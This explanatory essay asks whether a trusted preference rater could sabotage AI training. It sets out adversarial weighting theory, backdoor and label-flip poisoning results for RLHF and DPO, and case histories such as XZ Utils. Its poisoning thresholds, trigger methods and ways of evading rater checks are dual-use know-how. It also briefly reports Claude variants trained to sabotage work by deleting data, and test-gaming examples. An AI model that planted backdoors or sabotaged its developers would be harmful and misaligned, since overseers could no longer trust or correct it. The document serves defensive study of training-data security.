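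Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues then studied absolute loss in more detail in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert* (2021). They first considered a saboteur who must choose the sequence of truths and lies in advance. If the honest expert has accuracy μ, constant lying causes a total loss of at least (1 − μ)N over N rounds, and no other fixed sequence can exceed that figure by more than an amount that grows like √(N ln N). This difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks towards zero, so constant lying is nearly optimal in the long run. So is telling the truth for almost any length of time and then lying for the rest of the game.

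They found a fixed plan that did somewhat more harm than constant lying in simulations with many rounds. When the honest expert is 80% accurate, the saboteur repeats a pattern of one lie and four truths for the first half of the game, which keeps their weight roughly level, and then lies throughout the second half.

Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights is not very robust, since a naive liar can do nearly as much harm as a clever planner. But the result can also reassure a developer, because in the long run neither makes the system perform much worse per round than the honest expert would alone.

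A saboteur who can adapt does more damage. In *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) let the malicious expert see what has happened so far before deciding whether to lie. They proved that under the saboteur's best adaptive plan, the system's long-run average loss per round is more than 1 − μ and at most 1 − μ², where μ is the probability that the honest expert is right. If the honest expert is right 80% of the time, the loss is more than 0.20 and at most 0.36.

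In the proof of the lower limit, the saboteur alternates between lying and telling the truth. They start with half the weight and lie until the honest expert is right and the system catches the lie. If the system halves the weight of an expert who is wrong, this cuts the saboteur's share to a third. They then tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings their share back to a half. The lie that lowers the share adds 1/2 to the system's loss, while the truth that restores it removes only 1/3, so each cycle adds a net 1/6. A cycle takes 6.25 rounds on average, so the long-run loss is about 0.227 per round instead of 0.20.

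When all rounds matter equally and the system checks each one, a saboteur gains modestly from short bursts of honesty. This is an on-off attack, in which the saboteur alternates good and bad behaviour so that their score never falls far. It doesn't require a long period of building trust first.

Bayraktar and colleagues also propose a defence, which is to make the penalty for an error milder as time goes on. In round t an error multiplies the expert's weight by

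e^(−η), where η = √(8 ln 2 / t)

The factor is about 0.79 in round 100 and 0.98 in round 10,000, so the steps get smaller and the saboteur gains less by moving up and down between them. The paper guarantees that, whatever the saboteur does, the system's total loss over 10,000 rounds exceeds the honest expert's by at most about 118, so the long-run loss per round returns to 1 − μ.

The guarantee comes from a textbook theorem about a rule that recalculates all the weights in every round, applying the current penalty to each expert's total number of errors. The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies the previous weight by the current penalty, so old errors keep the harsher penalties of their time. A patient saboteur can exploit this by building a lead while errors are penalized heavily and lying once they are penalized lightly. Suppose the saboteur tells the truth for 1,000 rounds and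 then lies for 530, while the honest expert errs every fifth round. Under the printed formula, the system's total loss would be about 520, compared with 306 for the honest expert alone and a guaranteed maximum of about 352. Under the recalculating rule, the system's loss would be about 310.

A platform that becomes more lenient with experienced raters could make the same mistake. Even the correct version protects only the total over all rounds, so it doesn't stop a saboteur from helping on a thousand unimportant comparisons and doing harm on the few that matter.

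### Slow scores and one-time tests

In all these versions of multiplicative weights, the system punishes a lie before the next round begins. Real scores take longer to change. Salonen and Wiberg leave such delays out of their models but warn that they may be important. Sirur and Muller study them directly in *The Reputation Lag Attack*.

In the model, users pass on news about an attacker at irregular intervals. The attacker can treat a user well, cheat them or wait. Users refuse to deal with anyone whose known record is too bad. A reputation lag attack happens when a user accepts an attacker they would have refused if all the news had reached them.

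Sirur and Muller proved that if users count good and bad acts but ignore when they happened, no order of acts is better for an attacker than the patient saboteur's, which is to behave well, wait for reports of the good behaviour to spread, then cheat as often as possible before reports of the cheating spread. They also proved that more frequent communication between users never helps the attacker on average, and they suggest that scores which discount old behaviour would resist the attack better.

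Working out exactly how many times an attacker could cheat is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives a developer little protection, because an attacker can do harm without the best possible plan.

There is little evidence that people build trust in order to defect later. Sirur and Muller knew of no well-reported cases, although they suspect that observers may have classified some as other kinds of attack. In an earlier simulation of dishonest sellers by Kerr and Cohen, the lag attack made less profit than other attacks and defeated fewer trust systems. Sirur and Muller question that comparison, partly because the simulation delayed the buyer's discovery of the fraud but not the spread of the news.

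The two-expert example illustrates how much a delay can matter. After 50 truthful rounds, the saboteur has 1,024 times the honest expert's weight. If they then lie for 100 rounds and the system updates the weights after each one, the loss is about 30, compared with 20 for the honest expert alone. If the system updates the weights only after all 100 rounds, the loss is almost 100. For a developer who receives labels in weekly batches and reviews them a week later, the important number is how many labels a trusted rater can submit in two weeks.

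A one-time entry test is an extreme case, because the score never changes after the rater passes. Suppose the first 50 rounds are a test, and both experts count equally afterwards if they pass. A saboteur who lies from the start fails and does no harm, so the only workable plan is to be patient. A saboteur who passes and then lies in the next 15 rounds raises the loss in those rounds from 3 to 9. That is less than the 13.1 under multiplicative weights, because the test gives the saboteur only half the weight. But the saboteur would still have half the weight after another 100 lies.

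If raters have to pass a test to join but face no later checks, a saboteur only needs to behave well until they pass. Months of good work after that would gain the saboteur nothing unless they led to more tasks or a better position.

### If nobody reveals the right answer

Multiplicative weights requires known correct answers. This is reasonable for weather forecasts, since everyone finds out the next day whether it rained, but preference labels seldom have a known correct answer.

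Gold questions let the developer check answers against the truth on a small share of tasks. If the developer checks one task in 20 at random, a saboteur who is ten errors ahead can give about 250 false answers before losing the lead, compared with 12 or 13 if every task were checked. Building the lead also takes 20 times as long, about 1,000 rounds instead of 50, so the ratio of honest work to harm stays the same. But a saboteur who wants to corrupt only 50 comparisons could finish while still far ahead.

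Random checks are the favourable case for the defender. When the checks are easy gold questions, which don't cover close calls, a saboteur who lies only on close calls can build trust and exploit it at the same time. The theorems about when to switch from truth to lies then no longer apply, because the saboteur's answers to the checked questions stay truthful throughout.

Easy gold questions limit how far ahead a saboteur can get. If honest raters get 95% of them right, a saboteur with a perfect record after 100 questions has made only about five fewer errors than a typical honest rater. If each error halves a rater's weight, the saboteur has about 32 times the weight of that honest rater, and a milder penalty makes the lead smaller. Harder questions could give a skilled saboteur a bigger lead, but they would also give the developer a better chance of catching lies on close calls.

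Many systems fill the gaps by treating the raters' combined verdict as the truth, which can make things worse. Suppose the developer in the two-expert example scores both experts against the truth for the first 50 rounds and against their weighted verdict after that. The saboteur has almost all the weight by then, so each lie becomes the verdict, and the system records it as correct and halves the honest expert's weight for disagreeing. Fifteen lies would cause a loss of almost 15, and 1,500 would cause a loss of almost 1,500, while the saboteur's score kept improving. This is much less likely when many raters with similar weights judge each task, but most preference pairs have only one label.

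The assumption that the saboteur knows the right answer also needs adjusting. Etesami and colleagues defend it as a worst case and suggest that an expert who doesn't know the answer could copy the honest one to keep their credibility. A rater who wants to slant a model only needs to recognise the pairs that matter to them and do a competent job on the rest. That is easier than knowing the better answer on every pair, which the theorems assume the saboteur does.

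Finally, in these models, each lie does harm only in the round in which the saboteur tells it, and only the raters' weights carry over to the next. In practice, a preference label goes into a training set, and the developer may train an AI model on it weeks before anyone questions the rater. Lowering the rater's weight at that point limits the harm from their future labels, but the AI model has already learned from the old ones.

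## What a trusted rater's bad labels can do to a model

Researchers test how many bad labels it takes to do real harm to a model by corrupting part of a training set on purpose, which they call poisoning, and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the original data. They usually report the amount as a share of the data, which can be converted into days of work for one rater.

### The first experiments

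In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which would cost users money because companies often charge by length. They took a public set of about 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness and flipped 5% of the labels so that the longer answer won. They then trained a reward model on the result and used it to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model.

The average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86, and the poisoned model's answer was longer than the unpoisoned model's on 73% of test prompts. The researchers had carefully chosen which labels to flip, avoiding those that would most disturb the safety training. When they instead picked at random among pairs where the shorter answer had won, the poisoned model's answer was longer on only 57% of prompts. Random flips also did more visible damage, raising the share of harmful answers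 from 7% to 14%, compared with 10% for the carefully chosen flips.

A rater couldn't use the careful method, because it requires searching the whole dataset for the best labels to flip, and raters see only the pairs they are given. If the shorter answer was better in half of those pairs, a rater would have to label 10% of the dataset to flip 5% of it. The 57% figure is therefore a better guide to what one person could do, and it is a small effect.

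In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They used about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's early work, in which the same crowdworker wrote the prompt and judged the answers. They simulated a worker who added a secret word to some prompts and chose the more harmful answer to each.

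Bad labels on only 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, were enough to mislead the reward model. On prompts with the secret word, the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to about 43%, so it picked the harmful answer more often than not. On ordinary prompts its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

Changing the final model took ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. It then worked on many kinds of harmful requests, including topics that weren't in the training data. A backdoor limited mostly to prompts about murder needed 3%.

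Rando and Tramèr suggest that the second stage is harder to corrupt partly because honest raters disagree so often that the method has to tolerate wrong labels. The attacker also has less control there because the main model learns from answers it writes itself. A poisoned reward model can encourage harmful answers only when the main model produces some.

This attack requires a rater who writes prompts, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. Many raters only choose between answers, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an attacker who can change only the labels arguably the most realistic kind. Such a rater could still use an ordinary word as a trigger. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions containing "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions, compared with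 54% of the others.

### Training directly on preferences

DPO skips the reward model, so it lacks the second stage that made Rando and Tramèr's attack difficult. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on the same dataset. When they chose the comparisons to poison at random, they still had to poison 4% to 5% of the data to create a backdoor.

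An attacker with inside access could do the same damage by poisoning far less data. The researchers trained a model on the clean data, then used it to find the comparisons with the most influence on training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 model's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Poisoning the most influential 0.5% of comparisons gave an average rating of 3.4, the same as poisoning a random 4%.

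A rater would find this hard to exploit. The influential comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the two other models tested, and many raters, like Katya, don't know whose model they are training. A developer can also look for influential comparisons, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing those with the highest impact or giving them less weight.

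Without a trigger, the attack needed about 25% of the data even when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the most influential comparisons, and they call this impractical. One person would also have difficulty making a model worse in general. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The model trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%.

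### A share of the data or a fixed number

If a backdoor always needs 5% of the data, an attacker has to corrupt 5,000 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000, but 50,000 in a dataset of a million. If it needs a fixed number of corrupted comparisons, a bigger dataset gives no extra protection.

For preference labels, the theory favours a share. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a simplified form of DPO. In their model, the honest labels pull training away from the attacker's target with some total strength G, and each flipped label can offset at most 2β of it, where β is a setting of the training method. To reach the target exactly, the attacker therefore needs

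number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

If β is 0.1 and G is 100, the attacker must flip at least 500 labels. Doubling the dataset with more labels of the same kind would roughly double G, raising the minimum to about 1,000. Yang and colleagues also cite *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which found that when attackers add new comparisons instead of flipping old ones, the number they need also grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

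One of Rando and Tramèr's experiments supports the same conclusion. They ran the reinforcement-learning stage for two passes over data with 3% poisoning, so the model was trained on more poisoned prompts than in one pass with 5%. The backdoor worked, but less well than with 5%.

Experiments on other kinds of training data suggest that the number of bad examples an attacker needs stays roughly fixed as the dataset grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from bulk text. The experiments used models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of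 the largest model's training text.

They found the same pattern when they trained a finished model further on example answers. Raising the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many had to be poisoned to make the model obey harmful requests.

These results concern poisoned documents and example answers, which contain the exact text the attacker wants the model to imitate. A preference label only records which of two answers is better. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of preference poisoning hadn't tested how the mix of clean and poisoned data changes the result, so it remains possible that a fixed number of bad labels is enough whatever the size of the dataset. If that were true of the 212 comparisons that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward model, one rater labeling 60 a day could supply them in four days.

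Clean data can make poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A new copy trained on the combined lists gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

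The researchers propose that the effect comes from the contrast between the two kinds of list. If every list is for Michael, nothing in the data links German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists have the same task but a different name, which links German to the name. The effect also occurred with more worrying data, examples of a model gaming its tests. Mixing these with clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to 16% when the model was given the instruction used in the bad examples.

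Clarke and colleagues didn't test preference labels either, but a patient saboteur's record could have the same structure. A rater who is honest except when a certain company appears provides both bad labels and honest ones that contrast with them. If reward models respond in the same way, the honest labels would make the bad ones more effective, and a developer who trained a test model on the suspicious labels alone might see no harm in them. Inspecting the data may not catch the bad labels. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

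### How long one rater would need

In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 1% is 1,000 labels. A rater who spends eight minutes on each label would give 60 in an eight-hour day, and would need about 17 working days to label 1% of the set and about 83 to label 5%. A six-week contract has 30 working days, enough for 1.8%. If the shares from Rando and Tramèr's experiments carried over, 1.8% would be more than enough to mislead the reward model but not enough to change the final model.

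These figures apply only if every label is bad. A saboteur who lied in one label out of ten to protect their score would need 833 days to reach 5%, and longer if they started with a period of honest labeling.

A saboteur with a higher weight needs fewer days of bad labels to do the same harm. Under the log-odds rule, a rater trusted at 99% counts 3.3 times as much as one trusted at 80%. If a developer used those weights in training, and the saboteur's share of the total weight determined the harm, 26 days of bad labels at the higher weight would have the same effect as 83 days at the lower one.

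A saboteur needs more time when several raters judge each pair. With three raters and a majority vote, a lone saboteur decides the result only when the other two disagree. OpenAI's screened contractors disagreed about 27% of the time, and at that rate the saboteur would need 309 days to decide 5% of the pairs. Honest raters usually agree when one answer is plainly dangerous, so the saboteur would mostly decide close calls, which wouldn't serve many of a saboteur's purposes.

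| How the developer counts labels | Days to reach 1% | Days to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair, equal weights | 17 | 83 |
| One rater per pair, saboteur trusted at 99% and others at 80% | 5 | 26 |
| Three raters per pair, majority vote | 62 | 309 |
| Three raters per pair, saboteur trusted at 99% and others at 80% | 17 | 83 |

The last row combines the two. At 99%, the saboteur outvotes the other two raters on every pair. The developer pays for three labels per pair but gets no more protection against this person than a single label would give.

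The size of the workforce also matters. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had split the work equally, two of them could have corrupted 5% of the data. On a project with 10,000 raters and 100,000 labels, the average rater would supply ten labels, or 0.01% of the data.

A saboteur can also produce false pairs faster by reversing rankings. If each ranking yields 36 pairs, 139 reversed rankings would produce 5,000 false pairs. That would take about 14 days at ten rankings a day, although pairs that share a prompt probably teach a model less than the same number of separate pairs.

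### Why real pipelines may be harder to corrupt

The preference experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and much simpler training than companies use now. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about far larger ones. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. If the developer used fresh prompts, the main model would not be trained on the trigger.

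Companies also mix human labels with other data. If human preferences made up a fifth of the data in the relevant stage, a rater who supplied 5% of them would supply only 1% of the total. This dilution would help if the harm depends on the rater's share of the data, as the theory of preference poisoning suggests. It would help less if a fixed number of bad labels is enough, and Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that it could occasionally backfire. Clean data may work better when the model trains on it after the bad labels. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, though they didn't test whether one would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product.

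Training sets may also become smaller. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released model on the ten failures measured, such as deception and flattery. A rater could supply 5% of a set that small in two days. But the agent chose the training method, so this kind of work may leave human raters with less to do.

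AI graders are probably a stronger protection against obvious harm. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor worked in a system where the poisoned reward model was the only grader. A safety judge with a veto, like Microsoft AI's, should remove the reward for answering harmful requests even when the trigger is present. However, none of these experiments tested such a judge against poisoned labels.

AI graders and data generators can also spread the effects of bad labels. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data and assess new models. The German experiment showed that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through lists of numbers. A model with a bias from bad labels might therefore pass it to its successor after the rater had left.

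Developers test models before release, and there is encouraging evidence that these tests can catch blatant problems. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions, and a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost in the averages. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in models.

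A patient saboteur's effect could be much harder to spot than deleted files. An auditor would find a backdoor only by trying the trigger, and a mild slant only by comparing many answers on the affected subject. Wang and colleagues' poisoned reward model picked the safer answer 69% of the time, down from 70% before the poisoning.

### Feedback from product users

Someone who wants to corrupt a model could also use the thumbs-up button in a chat product instead of getting hired as a rater. Rando and Tramèr didn't test this, but they warn that preference data may become harder to check if companies automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted users. Unlike many paid raters, users write their own prompts, so they could insert a trigger.

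A single user supplies very little data, though. To provide 5% of a million ratings, an attacker would need 50,000 clicks, probably spread over many accounts to avoid attention. If users' ratings carry no trust score, the attacker would gain nothing by behaving well first. That would change only if the company began to favour feedback from accounts with a good history.

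## Recorded cases of trust built and then abused

No feedback rater is publicly known to have earned trust through honest work and then used it to sabotage a model. The closest case is an anonymous trainer who told 404 Media that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, apparently without first building a good record. Most recorded cheating by raters seems to have been motivated by pay, including the chatbot use that led to the dismissals Cox reported and the spam in Scale AI's work for Google.

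AI companies have caught other kinds of saboteur. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, fired an intern for sabotaging the training of its models, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing who deleted models and training data to free server space for personal use, and went to prison for it. The company could hardly miss the deletion because it stopped projects, which a few hundred slanted labels wouldn't do.

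A rater's sabotage becomes public only if someone notices that the model is behaving oddly, traces the problem to that person's labels, concludes that it was deliberate, and publishes the story. Suppose one in 10,000 of Outlier's roughly 900,000 freelancers, or 90 people, were patient saboteurs. If each of the four steps happened half the time, one case in 16 would become public, and the chance of hearing about none of the 90 would be only 0.3%. If each step happened a fifth of the time, the chance of hearing about none would be 87%.

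For slanted labels, the lower figure seems more realistic to me, because honest raters often disagree and companies have little reason to publicize such a failure. The lack of recorded cases is therefore fair evidence against widespread, blatant sabotage by raters, but weak evidence against a small amount of careful sabotage. Other fields offer better evidence about how people build and abuse trust.

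### Trust built in order to abuse it

The best-documented case is the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool found on nearly every Linux system. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan earned the authority to publish new versions, then hid a backdoor in one of them. (In ordinary software, a backdoor is a secret way into the computers that run it.)

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when Jia Tan sent a small, harmless file to the project's mailing list. More contributions followed, and they look fine even in hindsight. The project depended on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar started complaining that Collin was ignoring Jia Tan's contributions, although Collin had already accepted four. In June, after Kumar accused him of losing interest, Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and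 that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do. An account named Dennis Ens then expressed sympathy and urged Collin to hand over part of the project. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appear nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fake.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code among the project's test files, where nobody was likely to review it carefully, and the next day published a version that installed it. The code let the attacker run any command on vulnerable machines without logging in. When a debugging tool began to report errors caused by the backdoor, Jia Tan published a misleading fix, then a new version with the errors removed.

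Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor on 28 March while investigating why logins were using so much processing power. In TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*, he says the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". The attacker had spent almost 28 months preparing, and the backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days. By then the backdoored version had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux.

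Jia Tan's deceit was probably planned from the start, or close to it, since the fake supporters appeared within six months of the first contribution. But no one has identified the operator (Mastronardi, *Half a Second*, 2026), so a genuine contributor may have changed sides early on, or someone else may have taken over the account.

The XZ case shows that at least one attacker considered years of good work worthwhile. But the reward was unusually large. Jia Tan's promotion brought the power to publish releases, and a single bad release could open many computers to attack. A rater with a high score usually gets more tasks or more weight, and would still need to submit hundreds or thousands of bad labels to do much harm. Jia Tan's position was closer to that of a rater who becomes a reviewer, or who writes a rubric that an AI judge applies to every answer. Investigators could also prove what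 Jia Tan had done by analyzing the files, whereas a bad preference label can pass as a matter of taste.

An impostor on Wikipedia nearly won a similar promotion, to administrator. Administrators can delete pages and block users, and candidates need the support of fellow editors. Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021) records that the account Eostrix was two years old and had made 22,000 edits, about 30 a day. The final count was 123 in favour, one against and two neutral.

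Eostrix did not become an administrator, because Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee blocked the account during the vote. The committee had concluded, though not unanimously, that Eostrix was secretly run by Icewhiz, a user the Wikimedia Foundation had banned. *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) quotes an arbitrator who called the scheme a "very determined, carefully planned attempt to fool the community" and thought it would probably have worked if one committee member hadn't kept pursuing the matter.

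If the committee was right, Eostrix hid a past identity from the first edit. It is less clear whether Icewhiz wanted an administrator's powers from the beginning, or what they would have done with them. The voters could read everything Eostrix had written, and all but one of those who took a side supported the candidacy. It failed because of evidence about who the candidate was. A vendor's identity checks might likewise catch a rater who returns after a ban, but a saboteur with no history of misconduct could pass them under their real name.

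### Trust abused after a change of heart

Studies of fraud suggest that many people who betray an employer didn't plan it when they were hired. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 frauds in the American financial sector, 67 of them by insiders. On average, the insiders had worked for the organisation for more than five years before they started the fraud, and it took about 32 months to discover. For most of them, debt, resentment or an unguarded opportunity seems a likelier explanation than a plan to wait five years.

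These figures cover only people who were caught, and they may under-represent those who steal at once and leave. Still, they are a reason not to treat length of service as proof of loyalty. The average fraudster in this study began well after their first year, by which time a developer that relaxes its checks after a year of good work would already have relaxed them.

Some spies turn after years of service, while others join an agency already intending to betray it. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, largely because he needed money. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency, also in 1985. She became one of its leading analysts on Cuba and spied until her arrest in 2001. Both had good enough records to keep their access for years, and a score based on the quality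 of their work would not have shown which of them had joined as a spy.

Ames's route may be the more common one. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 Americans, almost two-thirds of whom volunteered to spy instead of being recruited. We can't tell from this when they decided to spy, but a person who already has access to secrets has much more to offer.

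Evidence from eBay concerns a milder form of abuse. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) reconstructed sellers' histories from customer feedback. After a seller's first negative rating, their weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. Just before sellers left the site, they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

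Some of these sellers may have decided to leave and stopped caring, or exploited their good reputation, as the enemy in Sobel's model would. Others may have run into trouble with stock or money, disappointed their customers and given up. The feedback fits all of these explanations, so it is not good evidence that anyone built a reputation in order to cheat. Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers tended to buy more early in their careers. That could be an easy way to earn good ratings, since a buyer only needs to pay promptly, but many sellers probably started out as ordinary customers.

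The eBay pattern suggests watching raters in the last weeks of a contract. The most likely problem in those weeks is hurried work, because most departing raters have no interest in changing the model.

A change of heart also removes the main drawback of patient sabotage. The models of when to defect treat the honest period as a sacrifice the saboteur makes to gain influence later. Someone who rated honestly for a year because they believed in the work, and then came to hate what the company was doing, made no such sacrifice.

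### Attacks on crowds without any trust

Some saboteurs attack without first building a good record, especially where none is required. In 2011 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team that could piece together five shredded documents. A team from the University of California San Diego put images of the pieces on a website where anyone could move them, and promised to share the prize. More than 3,600 people joined. They finished the first three puzzles in four days, which put the team in second place, but then someone wrecked their work on the fourth over three nights.

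In *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing*, the journalist Harris tracked down the attacker, whom the article calls Adam, a software engineer from a small rival team. Adam first scattered pieces that others had joined, then discovered a tool for moving many pieces at once and heaped them into piles. In the first attack, one person undid the work of 342 people in 416 moves and 55 minutes. That work had taken 39,299 moves over 38 hours.

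The San Diego team restored earlier versions of the puzzle, blocked accounts and limited how fast people could move pieces. Even so, hundreds of volunteers left, and those who stayed took nearly ten times as long to recover from setbacks. The team never finished the fourth puzzle.

Adam told Harris that the attack was "a spur of the moment kind of a thing". He thought the rules allowed it, and he enjoyed the mischief. An anonymous email to the team the day after the attacks complained that crowdsourcing was "basically cheating". The team had considered letting only its best performers move pieces. A trust score might well have stopped Adam, because someone acting on a whim is unlikely to spend days doing a jigsaw honestly first. Gating is useful against impulsive attackers like him, even though it wouldn't stop a patient one like Jia Tan.

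The investigation is also relevant to the lack of recorded cases involving raters. The team had a log of every move, and the damage was obvious. Yet Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist who later studied the log, needed six months to trace almost all of the destruction to two people. Many of the users who looked like attackers were honest players rushing to repair the puzzle. Preference labels have no known correct result, like the finished puzzle, that would show which ones were destructive.

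Adam recruited only a friend who happened to be at his house. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, tested whether an attacker could hire strangers instead. They paid 1,140 Mechanical Turk workers, with at least 140 in each version of the experiment. Each worker accepted a five-cent task that sent them to a second five-cent task, posted under a different customer's name. The second task was to type the text in an image, and the first sometimes included instructions on what to type.

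| What the first task asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the second task and report back | 73.8% completed it |
| Type "sun" for a scrawled "fun" that could be read several ways | 75.0% completed it |
| Type "sun" for a clearly written "length" | Significantly fewer completed it; 28% of those who saw the word typed "sun" |
| Copy the details of an obviously fake credit card | 62.1% completed it |
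| Copy the details of a credit card that looked real | 32.8% completed it |

Many workers refused to give an answer that was plainly false. When the false answer was plausible, however, they were as willing to take part as when the first task didn't interfere at all. The instruction also worked. Workers without instructions had mostly read the scrawled word as "gun", but "sun" became the most common answer among those who were instructed. Choosing between two chatbot answers of similar quality is much more like reading the scrawled word than the clear one. A rater who is told that a client prefers one style of answer might slant hundreds of labels without realising that they are helping an attacker.

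The 28% isn't an estimate of how many raters would sabotage a model, because these workers risked very little over one word, and some may have thought the strange instruction was a mistake or a test. The experiment also didn't involve building trust. But it does suggest that someone who wants trusted accounts could try to hire their owners. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) studied leaking information in a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*. They again found that about a third of workers were willing to pass on potentially sensitive material, and paying more doubled that number.

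### Who would spend months on it

Waiting costs a rater less than it cost Jia Tan, who worked on an unpaid project, because a rater earns wages in the meantime. At the median of $15 an hour in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, three months of full-time rating would bring in about $7,800. Someone who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere would give up about $18,200 over that time, which is a lot for a prankster but very little for a government.

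Governments also have a plausible motive to slant a model, since many people now ask chatbots about politics and war. Governments have shown interest in similar targets. *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon linked one group backed by North Korea to four attacks on open-source software since 2025. North Korea has also placed workers in remote jobs under stolen identities. In one American case, a helper in Arizona got these workers into more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. The main aim was to earn money, but the same method could put people into rating jobs, which are also remote. No public evidence shows that any government has done this to slant a model.

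A rival company is another possible saboteur. *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014) models two firms that compete for a prize by crowdsourcing and can pay to damage each other's work. Suppose one firm leads by so little that an attack would put the other ahead. The trailing firm attacks to take the lead, and the leader attacks only to cancel that out. If an attack costs a fraction q of the prize, the trailing firm attacks with probability q and the leader with probability 1 − q.

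The trailing firm attacks more often when attacks cost more, because the leader is less willing to pay for a counterattack. It attacks 10% of the time when an attack costs 10% of the prize, and 60% of the time when an attack costs 60%. Its chance of winning is the square of that rate, so it rises from 1% to 36%. Naroditskiy and colleagues conclude that making attacks more expensive doesn't deter them. In a version where attacks can fail, however, firms stop attacking once the cost is high enough compared with the chance of success.

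I doubt that this applies to the big AI companies. They aren't competing for a single prize, each would gain little from making a rival's model slightly worse, and getting caught could bring lawsuits and prosecutions, which the theoretical model leaves out. A small firm that wants chatbots to recommend its products has a more direct reason to interfere, and it needs to change only a narrow set of answers.

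Some people want to harm AI for its own sake. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that urges website owners to hide faulty code where AI companies' data collectors will pick it up. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies and consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. They have the motive, and perhaps the access, to sabotage ratings, but they chose a method that takes a website owner a few minutes, so someone with their aims would need a special reason to spend months working as a rater instead.

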